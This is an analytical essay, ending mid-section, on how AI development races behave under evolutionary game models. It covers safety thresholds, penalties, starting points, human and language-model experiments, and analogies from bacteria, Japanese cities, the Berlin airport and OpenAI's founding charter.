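Safety does better in an evenly split population, and so is risk-dominant, when ½ + 0 exceeds $(1-p_r)(s + s/2)$, or when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, safety is better for developers and imitation favours it. Between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if all were safe, but imitation favours unsafe work. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. Below 33%, unsafe work is better for developers and imitation favours it, and Han and colleagues advise regulators not to suppress it there.

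That advice depends on counting only the developers' payoffs. The paper checks that its results for a short race hold when a setback also hurts the rival, but its model leaves out the public. At a risk of 20%, and with the numbers used below, developers earn about 62 per round if all are unsafe and 51 if all are safe. If each setback also harmed outsiders by more than about 53 in the same units, the all-safe outcome would be better overall.

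### When the starting point decides

A population that is already safe stays safe only if a safe developer among safe developers earns more than a lone unsafe one. This is a different condition from risk dominance. With a very large prize, ½ must exceed $(1-p_r)s$, so the risk must be above $1 - 1/(2s)$, or 67% when $s$ is 1.5. This threshold, which is not in the paper, divides the dilemma zone in two, and a safe start can last only in the part above it.

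The following example is not in the paper but follows from its payoffs. Let $c = 1$, $b = 4$, $s = 1.5$ and $B/W = 100$, and suppose that unsafe work is never detected and that each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. A safe developer earns 51 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 152.4 against a safe rival and 77 against an unsafe one, each multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback.

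| Setback risk | Where competition leads |
|---|---|
| Below 34% | To all unsafe from any start, which also pays developers more |
| 34% to 67% | To all unsafe from any start, although all safe would pay developers more |
| 67% to 78% | To either, with the larger basin for unsafe |
| 78% to 99% | To either, with the larger basin for safe |
| Above 99% | To all safe from any start |

At a risk of 70%, an unsafe developer earns 45.7 against a safe rival and 23.1 against an unsafe one. Both uniform states are stable, since 51 beats 45.7 and 23.1 beats 0.6. If a share $x$ of developers is safe, the two kinds do equally well when

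$$51x + 0.6(1-x) = 45.7x + 23.1(1-x),$$

which gives $x = 0.81$. Safety spreads only if more than about 81% of developers start out safe. At a risk of 90% the same calculation gives 17%. The starting-point lever is therefore available at both risk levels, but at 70% it means getting nearly everyone to begin safe, and at 90% a small group of pioneers is enough.

At a risk of 50%, an unsafe developer earns 76.2 against a safe rival, well above 51, so safety cannot last from any start. Suppose a regulator now charges every unsafe developer a penalty $f$ per round, whether or not it suffers a setback. All-safe becomes stable once the penalty exceeds 76.2 − 51 = 25.2. All-unsafe stops being stable once it exceeds 38.5 − 0.6 = 37.9. Between these values both states are stable, and safety spreads if the share of safe developers is above

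$$x = \frac{37.9 - f}{12.7}.$$

A penalty of 20 changes nothing in the long run. With a penalty of 30, safety wins if at least 62% of developers start safe, and with a penalty of 36 that threshold falls to 15%. With a penalty of 40, safety wins from any starting point. The starting point therefore matters only when the penalty is large enough to make safety winnable but too small to guarantee it. A government that can't pass a penalty of 40 might still succeed with a penalty of 30 and a campaign to get most developers to commit to safety first.

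These results depend on the assumption that nobody gets the prize when an unsafe developer beats a safe one and then suffers a setback. The surviving developer might instead collect the prize, whether it is safe or unsafe. With the same numbers and no penalty, all-unsafe is then stable only below a risk of about 54%, while all-safe is still stable only above 67%. The two are never stable at the same level of risk, and between these thresholds the population settles into a mixture of safe and unsafe developers. The two peaks therefore depend on a setback to unsafe work destroying the prize for everyone, as it might if an accident led governments to ban the technology. If safe developers can take over a failed rival's customers, this race has one stable outcome at each level of risk, so a good starting point achieves little.

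### How large a change of payoffs has to be

Another recent model has the same pattern, although it is hard to see in the results. *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models three populations: AI companies that produce true or false information, users who adopt or ignore it, and regulators who regulate or do nothing. Producing true information costs a company 10. Under regulation, truthful companies receive a reward $F$ and untruthful ones pay a fine of $\alpha F$, so regulation creates an incentive of $F(1+\alpha)$ to be truthful. The simulations began with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each population on the cooperative side, giving 64 combinations. When the incentive was worth 2 or 4, all 64 starts led to the same bad state, in which companies produce falsehoods, users ignore them and regulators keep regulating without effect. When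 it was worth 11 or 22, all 64 led to truthful companies and users who adopt what they produce.

Li and colleagues ran these starts to check that the outcome did not depend on where the populations began. But with the same parameters, their stability conditions make both states stable when the incentive is between 4 and 10, a range the simulations skipped. With an incentive of 7 and every regulator already regulating, the populations reach the truthful state if more than half of the companies are truthful and more than half of the users adopt the information, and the other state if both shares are below half. Testing only weak and strong incentives can therefore miss that moderate ones produce two stable states.

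How large the penalty must be depends on the prize. The penalties of 25.2 and 37.9 are several times the product market of 4 per round. Han and colleagues include a simple form of regulation in which an unsafe developer who is caught loses that round's product income. At a risk of 50%, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival still earns 75 per round even if it is certain to be caught, compared with 51 for staying safe. A fine set as a share of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, also takes away current income, so it may be too small if companies are racing for something worth far more than their present sales.

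If the prize is very distant, product income determines the outcome and detection becomes important. A third type of developer in the paper also becomes important. It starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move, so it loses out to an unsafe rival in only one round. With $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and no detection, this conditional safety is risk-dominant against unsafe work above a risk of 25%, while unconditional safety needs a risk above 64%. When the prize is large and close, copying doesn't help, because the lead from one unsafe round is enough to win it.

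More competitors make safety harder to sustain. With $N$ developers in each race, the threshold for risk dominance rises to

$$1 - \frac{1}{s\,N\,(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N})},$$

which is 94% for five developers when $s$ is 1.5. The threshold above which developers are better off all being safe stays at 33%, so the dilemma zone grows. The reason is that one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from everyone else. A safe developer in a group of five can expect only a fifth of the prize, while a lone unsafe one gets all of it unless there is a setback.

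Developers can also change one another's payoffs without a regulator. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who can slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, though this slows them down too. If the punishment is strong enough to stop the unsafe rival altogether, punishers are risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone, even when it also stops them. Rewards work less directly. Safe developers can speed one another up, but those who accept this help without giving any always do better than those who give it. The population then tends to cycle from safe developers to unsafe ones, then to rewarders, then to safe developers who reward nobody. Neither lever gives such a cycle an end point, although rewards can still reduce the time the population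 spends unsafe.

The same study found that highly effective punishment suppresses unsafe development even at low risk, where unsafe development gives developers higher payoffs. Rewards don't have this side effect, so the study recommends them while the risk is still unknown, and penalties when the risk is known to be high. The study again counts only developers' payoffs, so the case for rewards under uncertainty is weaker if harm to the public also counts.

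### Why long-run averages ignore the start

Although the race can have two stable states, the main results of *To regulate or not* give a single set of long-run frequencies for each combination of risk and speed, regardless of how the population began. The starting point doesn't matter because the model combines imitation with rare, random switches of strategy. Imitation alone can never change a population in which everyone does the same thing, because there is nobody different to copy. But given unlimited time, one of these switches eventually spreads a new strategy through the whole population, whichever state it is in. The long-run frequencies are the shares of time the population spends in each state.

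Two papers published in the same issue of *Econometrica* established the general idea. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, showed that continual random switches select the risk-dominant state in games with two strategies and two stable states. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that when players only occasionally make mistakes, they typically spend almost all of the long run in one of the stable states. The argument rests on how many players must switch at once to leave each state. With a hundred developers in the example with a risk of 90%, leaving the unsafe state takes about 17 simultaneous switches to safety, while leaving the safe state takes about 83 the other way. If switches are rare, 83 at once are so much less likely than 17 that the population spends almost all its time safe.

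But even 17 developers are very unlikely to switch at once. If each has a 1% chance of switching in any period, this happens about once in 3 × 10¹⁵ periods. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes that the economist Glenn Ellison raised this objection in 1993, and that later work found shorter waits when a population can move from one state to the other through a series of close intermediate states. It also cites Bergin and Lipman's 1996 result that suitable rates of random switching can make any stable state prevail in the long run. If developers try cutting corners more often than they try caution, the risk-dominant state need not prevail.

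Han and colleagues' developers don't need to switch all at once, because their imitation is itself noisy. A developer with payoff $f_A$ copies one with payoff $f_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f_B - f_A)}},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of selection. When $\beta$ is 0.1 and the other developer earns 10 more, this probability is 73%. When the other earns 10 less, it is still 27%, so a losing strategy sometimes spreads by luck. Let $Z$ be the number of developers, and let $d_j$ be how much more the deviants earn than the rest when there are $j$ of them. The chance that a single deviant's strategy takes over the whole population is

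$$\rho = \left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{Z-1} e^{-\beta(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_i)}\right)^{-1}.$$

The paper uses this formula for a hundred developers. Applying it to the example, with $\beta = 0.1$, shows how much the number of developers matters:

| Chance that one deviant takes over | 5 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk 90%:** unsafe deviant, others safe | 1% | less than 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
| **Risk 90%:** safe deviant, others unsafe | 16% | 1 in 6,600 |
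| **Risk 70%:** unsafe deviant, others safe | 62% | 1 in 1,100 |
| **Risk 70%:** safe deviant, others unsafe | 1 in 1,900 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

At a risk of 90%, a group of a hundred developers who start safe will in practice stay safe forever, and a group of five will stay safe through about a hundred defections. Setting the strength of selection to $\beta = 0.01$ raises the chance that an unsafe deviant takes over the group of a hundred from practically zero to about one in 70 million.

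With five developers and a risk of 70%, all-safe is stable in the sense that a developer who defects earns 45.7 instead of 51. But the other four lose even more, because each now has one unsafe rival among its four possible opponents and earns only 38.4 on average. Since developers imitate whoever is ahead, they copy the defector, even though its defection left everyone worse off. The number of leading AI companies is much closer to five than to a hundred. If they judge themselves against their rivals rather than against their own past results, a good start may be much less durable than a calculation for large populations suggests.

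### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a short version of the race for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 338 are in the main regressions. Participants played in pairs, and in every round each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Round payoffs were the same as in the example: 1 each if both were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and 2.4 for an unsafe player against 0.6 for a safe one.

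Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback and lose all their points from the race. A player who always chose Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of a setback, depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The paper calculates that if players could only be always safe or always unsafe, an all-safe and an all-unsafe population would both be stable for maximum risks between 51.5% and 92.1%. Under the same payoffs, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should make safety far easier to establish, because the starting share of safe players it needs would fall from about 68% to about 3%.

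Changing the maximum risk made no visible difference in the experiment. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time on average when the maximum risk was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. This was the main comparison that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They had also planned to test whether people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, predicted unsafe play, and found that it did not.

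The researchers added the 10% group later, after participants had behaved differently from the original model's predictions. These players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, and the difference from the other two groups was barely significant in simple tests. But this group played on later dates and had a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that changing this payoff changed behaviour.

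The more interesting findings are exploratory: Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after seeing the null results. The clearest is that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Even this finding is uncertain. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the corresponding coefficient is less than half as large as in the main analysis and not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent copying may come from differences between pairs.

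People who chose Unsafe in the first round had about a third higher odds of choosing it later, though the link becomes weaker and only marginally significant once the regression includes recent moves. The link may reflect differences between people rather than an effect of the starting point, since a bold person may choose Unsafe in both early and late rounds. To find out whether a first move has lasting consequences, an experimenter would have to assign first moves at random.

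The finding in the paper's title is the least secure. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant ($p = 0.048$), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the first move. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimate changes sign, meaning that being ahead was associated with more unsafe play. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

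Real players also have more options than "always safe" and "always unsafe", and this changes which states are stable. Suppose a player chooses Unsafe in the first round and then copies the rival. Against someone who is always safe, this player finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the player's chance of a setback is 10% and the expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 if both are always safe. So unconditional safety isn't stable at any of the three risk levels once such players exist.

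At a maximum risk of 90%, Fernández Domingos and Han find a different stable strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival. Against an unsafe rival, a player using it stays half a step behind to the end but never faces the setback, and at such a high risk this is better than winning. The result depends on the rule that losers bear no risk. In reality, a company that comes second with careless work can still cause an accident. Even so, the result is another reason for caution about counting peaks, since adding one strategy to the list can remove a peak.

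### Language models playing the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models, compared with 56% for humans. Behaviour varied widely from person to person but stayed within a narrow range for most of the models.

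Some AI models responded to the risk level far more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. The evolutionary model also predicts a sharp drop in unsafe play, from 99.2% at a maximum risk of 10% and 98.0% at 60% to 1.9% at 90%. But Claude Opus 5's overall unsafe rate of 33% suggests it had already switched to safety at 60%. If AI agents react more strongly to payoffs than people do, penalties could work better on them, though one stylised game is weak evidence for that.

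It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. Its choices also depended on irrelevant labels. The researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the game as several different stories. Some stories changed the model's behaviour by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the race much better, but the study does not establish this.

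Instructions had the largest effect. In separate runs, Pham and colleagues told models that they were playing for an executive whose attitude to risk was set at one of six levels. Going from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company can choose such an instruction when it deploys an agent, but this result does not clearly favour the starting-point lever, because the instruction was repeated in the prompt for every decision. The runs did not test whether a cautious instruction given only once would still affect play after several rounds against an unsafe rival.

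## Bacteria, bombed cities and a displaced airport: tests of whether starting points last

To test whether starting points last, a researcher can give competitors different starts, expose them all to the same payoffs and wait. If the landscape has a single peak, the differences should disappear. If they persist, the landscape may have several peaks, or the differences may not affect success. AI companies are too few and too young for a clean version of this test, but biologists have run it on bacteria, and economists have found historical events that approximate it for cities and an airport.

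### Bacteria with different pasts

In *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*, Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995) measured three influences on how bacteria evolve. They took several ancestors with different evolutionary pasts, founded several populations from each, and let all the populations evolve in identical environments. *Adaptation* is the change in the average across all the populations. *Chance* is the variation among populations with the same ancestor, which started out identical. *History* is the remaining variation between the descendants of different ancestors.

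An invented example with two ancestors shows how this works:

| | Ancestor A | A's three populations later | Ancestor B | B's three populations later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fitness** | 1.0 | 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 |
| **Cell size** | 1.0 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 |

Average fitness rises from 1.2 to 1.8, and the difference of 0.4 between the ancestors disappears, leaving only variation due to chance. Average cell size rises by only 0.2, and the difference of 1.0 between the ancestors remains at the end.

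The example exaggerates what Travisano and colleagues found. In two experiments, populations in identical environments reached similar fitness whatever their history. But history affected cell size more, and cell size was only weakly correlated with fitness.

Populations of bacteria can reach similar fitness without becoming alike. The researchers behind the LTEE, a long-term evolution experiment with replicate populations of bacteria, describe on its website how fitness rose along very similar, though not identical, paths in all of them. They find this unsurprising because fitness combines the effects of many underlying changes, and different changes can add up to much the same total. On a landscape, such populations are at about the same height but possibly in different places.

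In *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* (2021), Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues applied the same method to *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that causes infections many drugs can't treat. They took six strains that had evolved for about 80 generations in rising doses of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Three had grown floating freely in liquid and three in biofilms, the layers that bacteria form on surfaces. The researchers then used each strain to start six new populations, three in the antibiotic ceftazidime and three in the antibiotic imipenem.

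After three days in a weak dose of ceftazidime, history accounted for 61.7% of the combined effect of the three influences on resistance to the drug, and selection accounted for 30.7%. After 12 days and much stronger doses, history's share had fallen to 31.4% and selection's had risen to 47.8%. In imipenem, history's share after 12 days was 33.2%.

The differences between the strains narrowed, because those that began with less resistance gained more. The fall in history's share is not enough to show this, since the three shares must add up to 100% and history's would fall even if resistance rose in every strain and the strains stayed equally far apart. However, the design may exaggerate how much of the initial difference lasted. The researchers set each population's doses according to its ancestor's resistance, ending at four times the dose that stopped the ancestor from growing. Strains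 that were more resistant at the start therefore faced higher doses at the end, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

Resistance to the first antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, is a closer parallel to a company's founding values, because that resistance was no longer directly useful to the bacteria. On average it did not change, and after 12 days in imipenem, history accounted for 75% of the variation in ciprofloxacin resistance. But some of the biofilm strains were resistant to ciprofloxacin because of a mutation that made them more vulnerable to the new drugs. This mutation reverted eight times, and ciprofloxacin resistance declined with it. A founding value might likewise last as long as it is only a small disadvantage, and disappear when new conditions make it a large one.

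All this followed from a very short history of one to three mutations per strain. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, a review of such experiments, Blount (2018) concludes that repeatable outcomes are common, at least for broad features such as which genes change. But selection becomes less able to make lineages converge as they accumulate more differences. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues found that even fitness can depend on both distant ancestry and recent adaptation.

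### A rugged landscape that is easy to climb

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured a fitness landscape directly in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They edited a stretch of nine DNA letters in one gene of the bacterium *E. coli*. Each letter can take four forms, so the stretch has $4^9 = 262{,}144$ possible variants. They grew all the variants together in a low dose of the antibiotic trimethoprim, and calculated the fitness of 99.7% of them from how much more or less common each became.

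About 93% of the variants did not work. The remaining 18,000 or so included the 514 peaks that Chen and Tang cite. That is close to the 640 or so peaks (18,000/28) expected if 18,000 designs with 27 neighbours each had completely random heights, the most rugged case of the NK model. On 408 of the 514 peaks, the bacteria did worse than with the normal gene, and only 74 peaks were high.

When Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations starting from random variants, 76.5% reached a high peak, although Wright had worried that populations on such a landscape would get stuck on low ones. The high peaks have very wide slopes: uphill routes lead to a typical high peak from about 94,000 variants, but to a typical low peak from only 28. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares the high peaks to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn.

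These slopes overlap so much that almost half of all variants have uphill routes to each of the 74 high peaks. A thousand simulated populations started from the same variant typically ended up on about 30 different high peaks. So even when there are many peaks, the starting point does not necessarily decide the outcome, because luck can determine which peak a population climbs.

The start still mattered in another way, since 209 of the 1,000 starting variants tested this way produced no population that reached a high peak. Fewer than a quarter of populations failed overall, so these bad starts must account for most of the failures. Someone choosing a starting point on this landscape has good reason to avoid the bad fifth, but little reason to choose carefully among the rest.

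All 74 high peaks are also alike in the feature that mattered most, because each has one of two chemically similar building blocks at a key position in the protein. The rest of the stretch varies, and those differences can become important when conditions change. Some of the variants found on high peaks also protect against a modified form of the antibiotic, but at least one does not. Similarly, AI companies that do equally well today could react very differently to a new law.

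Papkou and colleagues studied only nine letters of one gene, a tiny part of a bacterium's DNA, and they don't know whether other landscapes are as easy to climb. Their result shows that counting peaks is not enough to judge how much a starting point matters. That depends on how far the basins of good and bad peaks overlap, which nobody has measured for companies.

### Japanese cities after the bombing

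The bombing of Japan in the Second World War changed the relative sizes of its cities but not their locations. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) studied 303 Japanese cities that had more than 30,000 inhabitants in 1925. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities, destroying almost half of their buildings and killing about 300,000 people. Some cities lost as much as half their population to death and flight. About 80% of the cities in the study were almost untouched, so the bombed cities can be compared with them.

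Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth between 1940 and 1947 with its growth afterwards. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of the wartime change that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. They estimated how strongly that part predicted later growth. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the losses were permanent, and −1 would mean that later growth had fully reversed them.

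The estimate for 1960 was −1.05, a complete recovery within 15 years of the war. But bombers may have hit fast-growing cities harder, and those cities would have grown quickly afterwards anyway. Adjusting for pre-war growth changes the coefficient to −0.76 in 1960 and −1.03 in 1965, so recovery took somewhat longer but was complete by 1965. Government money for rebuilding explains little of the recovery. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960, when these cities grew by between 55% and 96%.

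Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery mainly to geography, since coasts, rivers and plains were as useful after the bombing as before. Japan's regional population densities in 1600 and 1998 have a correlation of 0.76, even though the country moved from farming to heavy industry and its population grew about tenfold between those dates.

But many residents may have just gone home. In the cities with casualties, only 1% of the population died on average, and most of the wartime population decline was due to people fleeing. Returning residents cannot be the whole explanation for Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed at least 20.8% of the population, or for Nagasaki, where the figure was at least 8.5%. Both cities returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer.

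According to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, which uses data for individual city blocks, Hiroshima's destroyed centre was the main hub of business again within five years, and the natural advantages that the researchers could measure do not explain why. People may have gone back partly because they expected others to do the same. If so, the city's centre could have formed in any of several places, and people chose the old one partly because they remembered it.

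A recovery does not show that there is only one peak. In the game of careful and hasty firms, both "all careful" and "all hasty" are stable, and the dividing line is at two thirds. If a shock turns a quarter of an all-careful population hasty, carefulness recovers completely, and an observer would see no sign of the other peak. The bombing, terrible as it was, may also have been too small a push. The recovery does rule out flat ground, where the bombed cities would have stayed at their new relative sizes.

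The same limit applies to Davis and Weinstein's follow-up study, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), which covers eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities. They found that cities typically recovered their particular industries as well as their populations, and they found no support for several stable states.

### The airport that did not move back

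In 1937 Berlin had the largest airport in Europe. By the 1980s Frankfurt had replaced Berlin as Germany's *air hub*, the airport where passengers change planes. In *History and Industry Location* (working paper 2007, journal article 2011), Redding, Sturm and Wolf use Germany's division and reunification to test whether such a change can outlast its cause.

After the war West Berlin was an island inside East Germany, about 200 kilometres from the West German border. Frankfurt's airport overtook it by 1960. The two cities' shares of passengers almost exactly changed places:

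| Share of air passengers | Berlin | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|
| **1937, pre-war Germany** | 30.8% | 9.5% |
| **1988, West Germany** | 8.4% | 36.5% |

Germany reunified in 1990, and in 1991 its parliament voted to move back to Berlin, but the air hub stayed in Frankfurt. Redding and colleagues compared growth trends in the 1980s with those from 1992 to 2002 and found no sign that reunification had helped Berlin relative to Frankfurt (p = 0.85).

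Redding and colleagues tested whether Frankfurt kept the hub because it had become the better location, looking at several possible advantages. The average distance to the destinations in their data was almost the same from Frankfurt (3,818 kilometres) as from Berlin (3,838). In 2002, about 4.6 million departing passengers had started their journey within 50 kilometres of Frankfurt's airport, compared with 5.1 million for Berlin. Frankfurt had more passengers overall because it was the hub, and about half of those departing were changing planes.

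Comparison with other countries also suggests that Germany's hub would probably still be in Berlin if the country had not been divided. Among the 16 European countries in the comparison, Germany was the only one whose leading airport in 1937 had lost that position by 2002. It was also the only one whose leading airport was not in its largest city.

Frankfurt's rise was also partly an accident. Before the war, Frankfurt, Munich, Hamburg and Cologne each had roughly 10% of the passengers. In 1948 the US military chose Frankfurt as its European air terminal, and the airport gained a second runway during the Berlin airlift, when aircraft supplied the blockaded city. This early advantage seems to have been enough for Frankfurt to take over.

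The data end only 12 years after reunification, which may be too early to show a return to Berlin, since the bombed Japanese cities took up to 20 years to recover. But there was no sign of a slower return in the airports' plans. Frankfurt planned to add capacity for about 12.5 million departing passengers a year by 2015, more than the roughly 10 million that Berlin's entire new airport could handle at its opening.

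### Why the cities recovered and the hub stayed away

One difference is how long the disturbance lasted. The heaviest bombing of Japan took place within five months, too little time for other cities to take over Hiroshima's role. Roads, property rights and some buildings also survived and guided the rebuilding. Redding and colleagues suggest that such a short bombing campaign may be a weak test, because people choose locations with the future in mind and can't easily recover what they have already invested. Frankfurt, by contrast, had four decades to build runways and attract connecting flights. In the 1980s fewer than 10% of West Germans expected to see reunification in their lifetimes, so there was little reason to hold back from investing in Frankfurt.

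The other difference is how much better the old location was than the new one. A port can't move inland, but an air hub could do about equally well in several German cities, and moving it is very expensive. Redding and colleagues assume a profit of €10 per passenger and a discount rate of 3%, which gives an extra 2.5 million passengers a year a present value of about €0.86 billion. Berlin's new terminal was going to cost about €2 billion and had at most a third of the capacity needed to replace Frankfurt, so a full replacement would cost at least €6 billion. To justify the move, Berlin would have had to attract about 17 million more passengers a year than Frankfurt, whose total was 24 million.

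The hub therefore stays wherever it happens to be, unless the benefits of another city exceed the cost of moving there. A founding rule at a company could last for the same reason if undoing it requires a lawsuit or the consent of people who benefit from it.

The airport case is also evidence about changing payoffs. Division changed Berlin's starting point, but it also made the city a bad place for a hub for more than 40 years, and the effect remained after division ended. A temporary change in payoffs can thus move competition to a different peak and leave it there, so a law might not have to last forever to have a permanent effect. But Redding and colleagues stress that such a policy must be credible to work. Companies that expect a penalty to lapse in two years may wait it out instead of reorganising.

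### When a lead in AI becomes permanent

For AI, the difference people measure most often is a lead in capability. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models when such a lead between two competing economies fades and when it becomes permanent. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a lead that reinforces itself until nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance in time. Similar feedback could operate between companies.

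The leader may have better AI, wider use of AI, more hardware to run it on and more capital. Better AI makes wider use worthwhile, use generates experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation by the follower tends to shrink the lead.

A simplified example, which is not from the report, shows how the balance can tip. Suppose imitation removes 20% of the leader's advantage in technology each year, and 20% of its advantage in use. Each advantage also adds a fraction $c$ of its own size to the other. If $T$ is the lead in technology and $D$ the lead in use, then

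$$T_{\text{next}} = 0.8\,T + c\,D, \qquad D_{\text{next}} = 0.8\,D + c\,T.$$

If the two leads start equal, each is multiplied by $0.8 + c$ every year. With $c = 0.1$, they shrink to a tenth of their size in about 22 years. With $c = 0.3$, they grow tenfold in about 24 years, although either would shrink without the other.

The size of the first lead affects how long it takes to become overwhelming, but not whether it grows. The starting point determines who dominates if anyone does, but whether anyone does depends on the strength of the feedback and the speed of imitation, which payoffs and policy can change.

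Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, in which leads sometimes faded and sometimes grew to extremes. Permanent dominance could come from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, or from ordinary reinvestment. The follower did much better by acting while the gap was small. Late action could still delay or prevent dominance that came from reinvestment, but it rarely worked against an intelligence explosion. The simulations can't show which pattern is more likely in reality, because the true parameter values are unknown. The main model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that people can deploy it reliably, so it leaves out accidents and loss of control.

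The best models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, currently trail the best closed models available to the public in general capability by months rather than years. The gap may be longer for particular skills such as cybersecurity, and this comparison leaves out models that companies have not released.

A short lead isn't necessarily fading. If capability doubled every six months by some measure, a follower that stayed three months behind would always have about 71% of the leader's capability. To tell whether a lead is fading, observers need to track how the gap changes over time, along with the gaps in use and hardware, which benchmarks don't measure. Sytsma recommends watching how fast deployment and hardware investment grow, and how much AI improves from being used.

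Founding values and rules might last even if the lead disappeared. Capability is close to what customers pay for, so it resembles the bacteria's fitness, which became similar in populations with very different pasts. A rule about who can dismiss the chief executive may be more like cell size. Two companies could sell equally good models for years and still differ in such a rule, because it has little effect on sales or because changing it would cost too much.

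A company could also keep its lead but drop a founding commitment that had become a disadvantage, much as the bacteria lost their old resistance when it made them vulnerable to a new drug. Researchers can't use benchmark scores to tell these cases apart. They need a record of what the company promised at the start, how much keeping the promise disadvantaged it once rivals appeared, and what it then did.

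## OpenAI's founding structure and Anthropic's safety policy under competition

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to improve the starting point of AI competition, OpenAI's with a nonprofit and a public charter, and Anthropic's with an unusual board and, later, a written promise to pause.

People study OpenAI and Anthropic because they became famous, which limits what their histories can show. A company whose founding rules made it too slow to raise money would probably be unknown today, so these two cases may make caution look more compatible with success than it is. The public record is biased the other way, because the press reports broken promises more often than kept ones. The two histories can show that something is possible, such as investors getting a founding rule rewritten, but not how often it happens or what either company would have done without rivals.

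### OpenAI's nonprofit, Charter and profit cap

In December 2015, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that would work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations.

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

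In the race game, a careful leader loses everything to a hasty rival. A rival that would rather help the leader than overtake it removes that danger, so OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help could have made a real difference. But OpenAI kept the right to judge which projects were value-aligned and left the details to later agreements. The trigger also suits a race with one clear leader. If two companies each have a 60% chance of success within two years, both meet it, and under identical charters each would have to stop and help the other. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise and still competes with all its main rivals.

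The Charter also contained a reason to race. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Staying at the cutting edge was expensive, and in March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later.

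OpenAI gave the cost of computing as its reason, but that is hard to separate from competition, because a laboratory with no rivals could have waited for cheaper chips.

### Five days in November 2023

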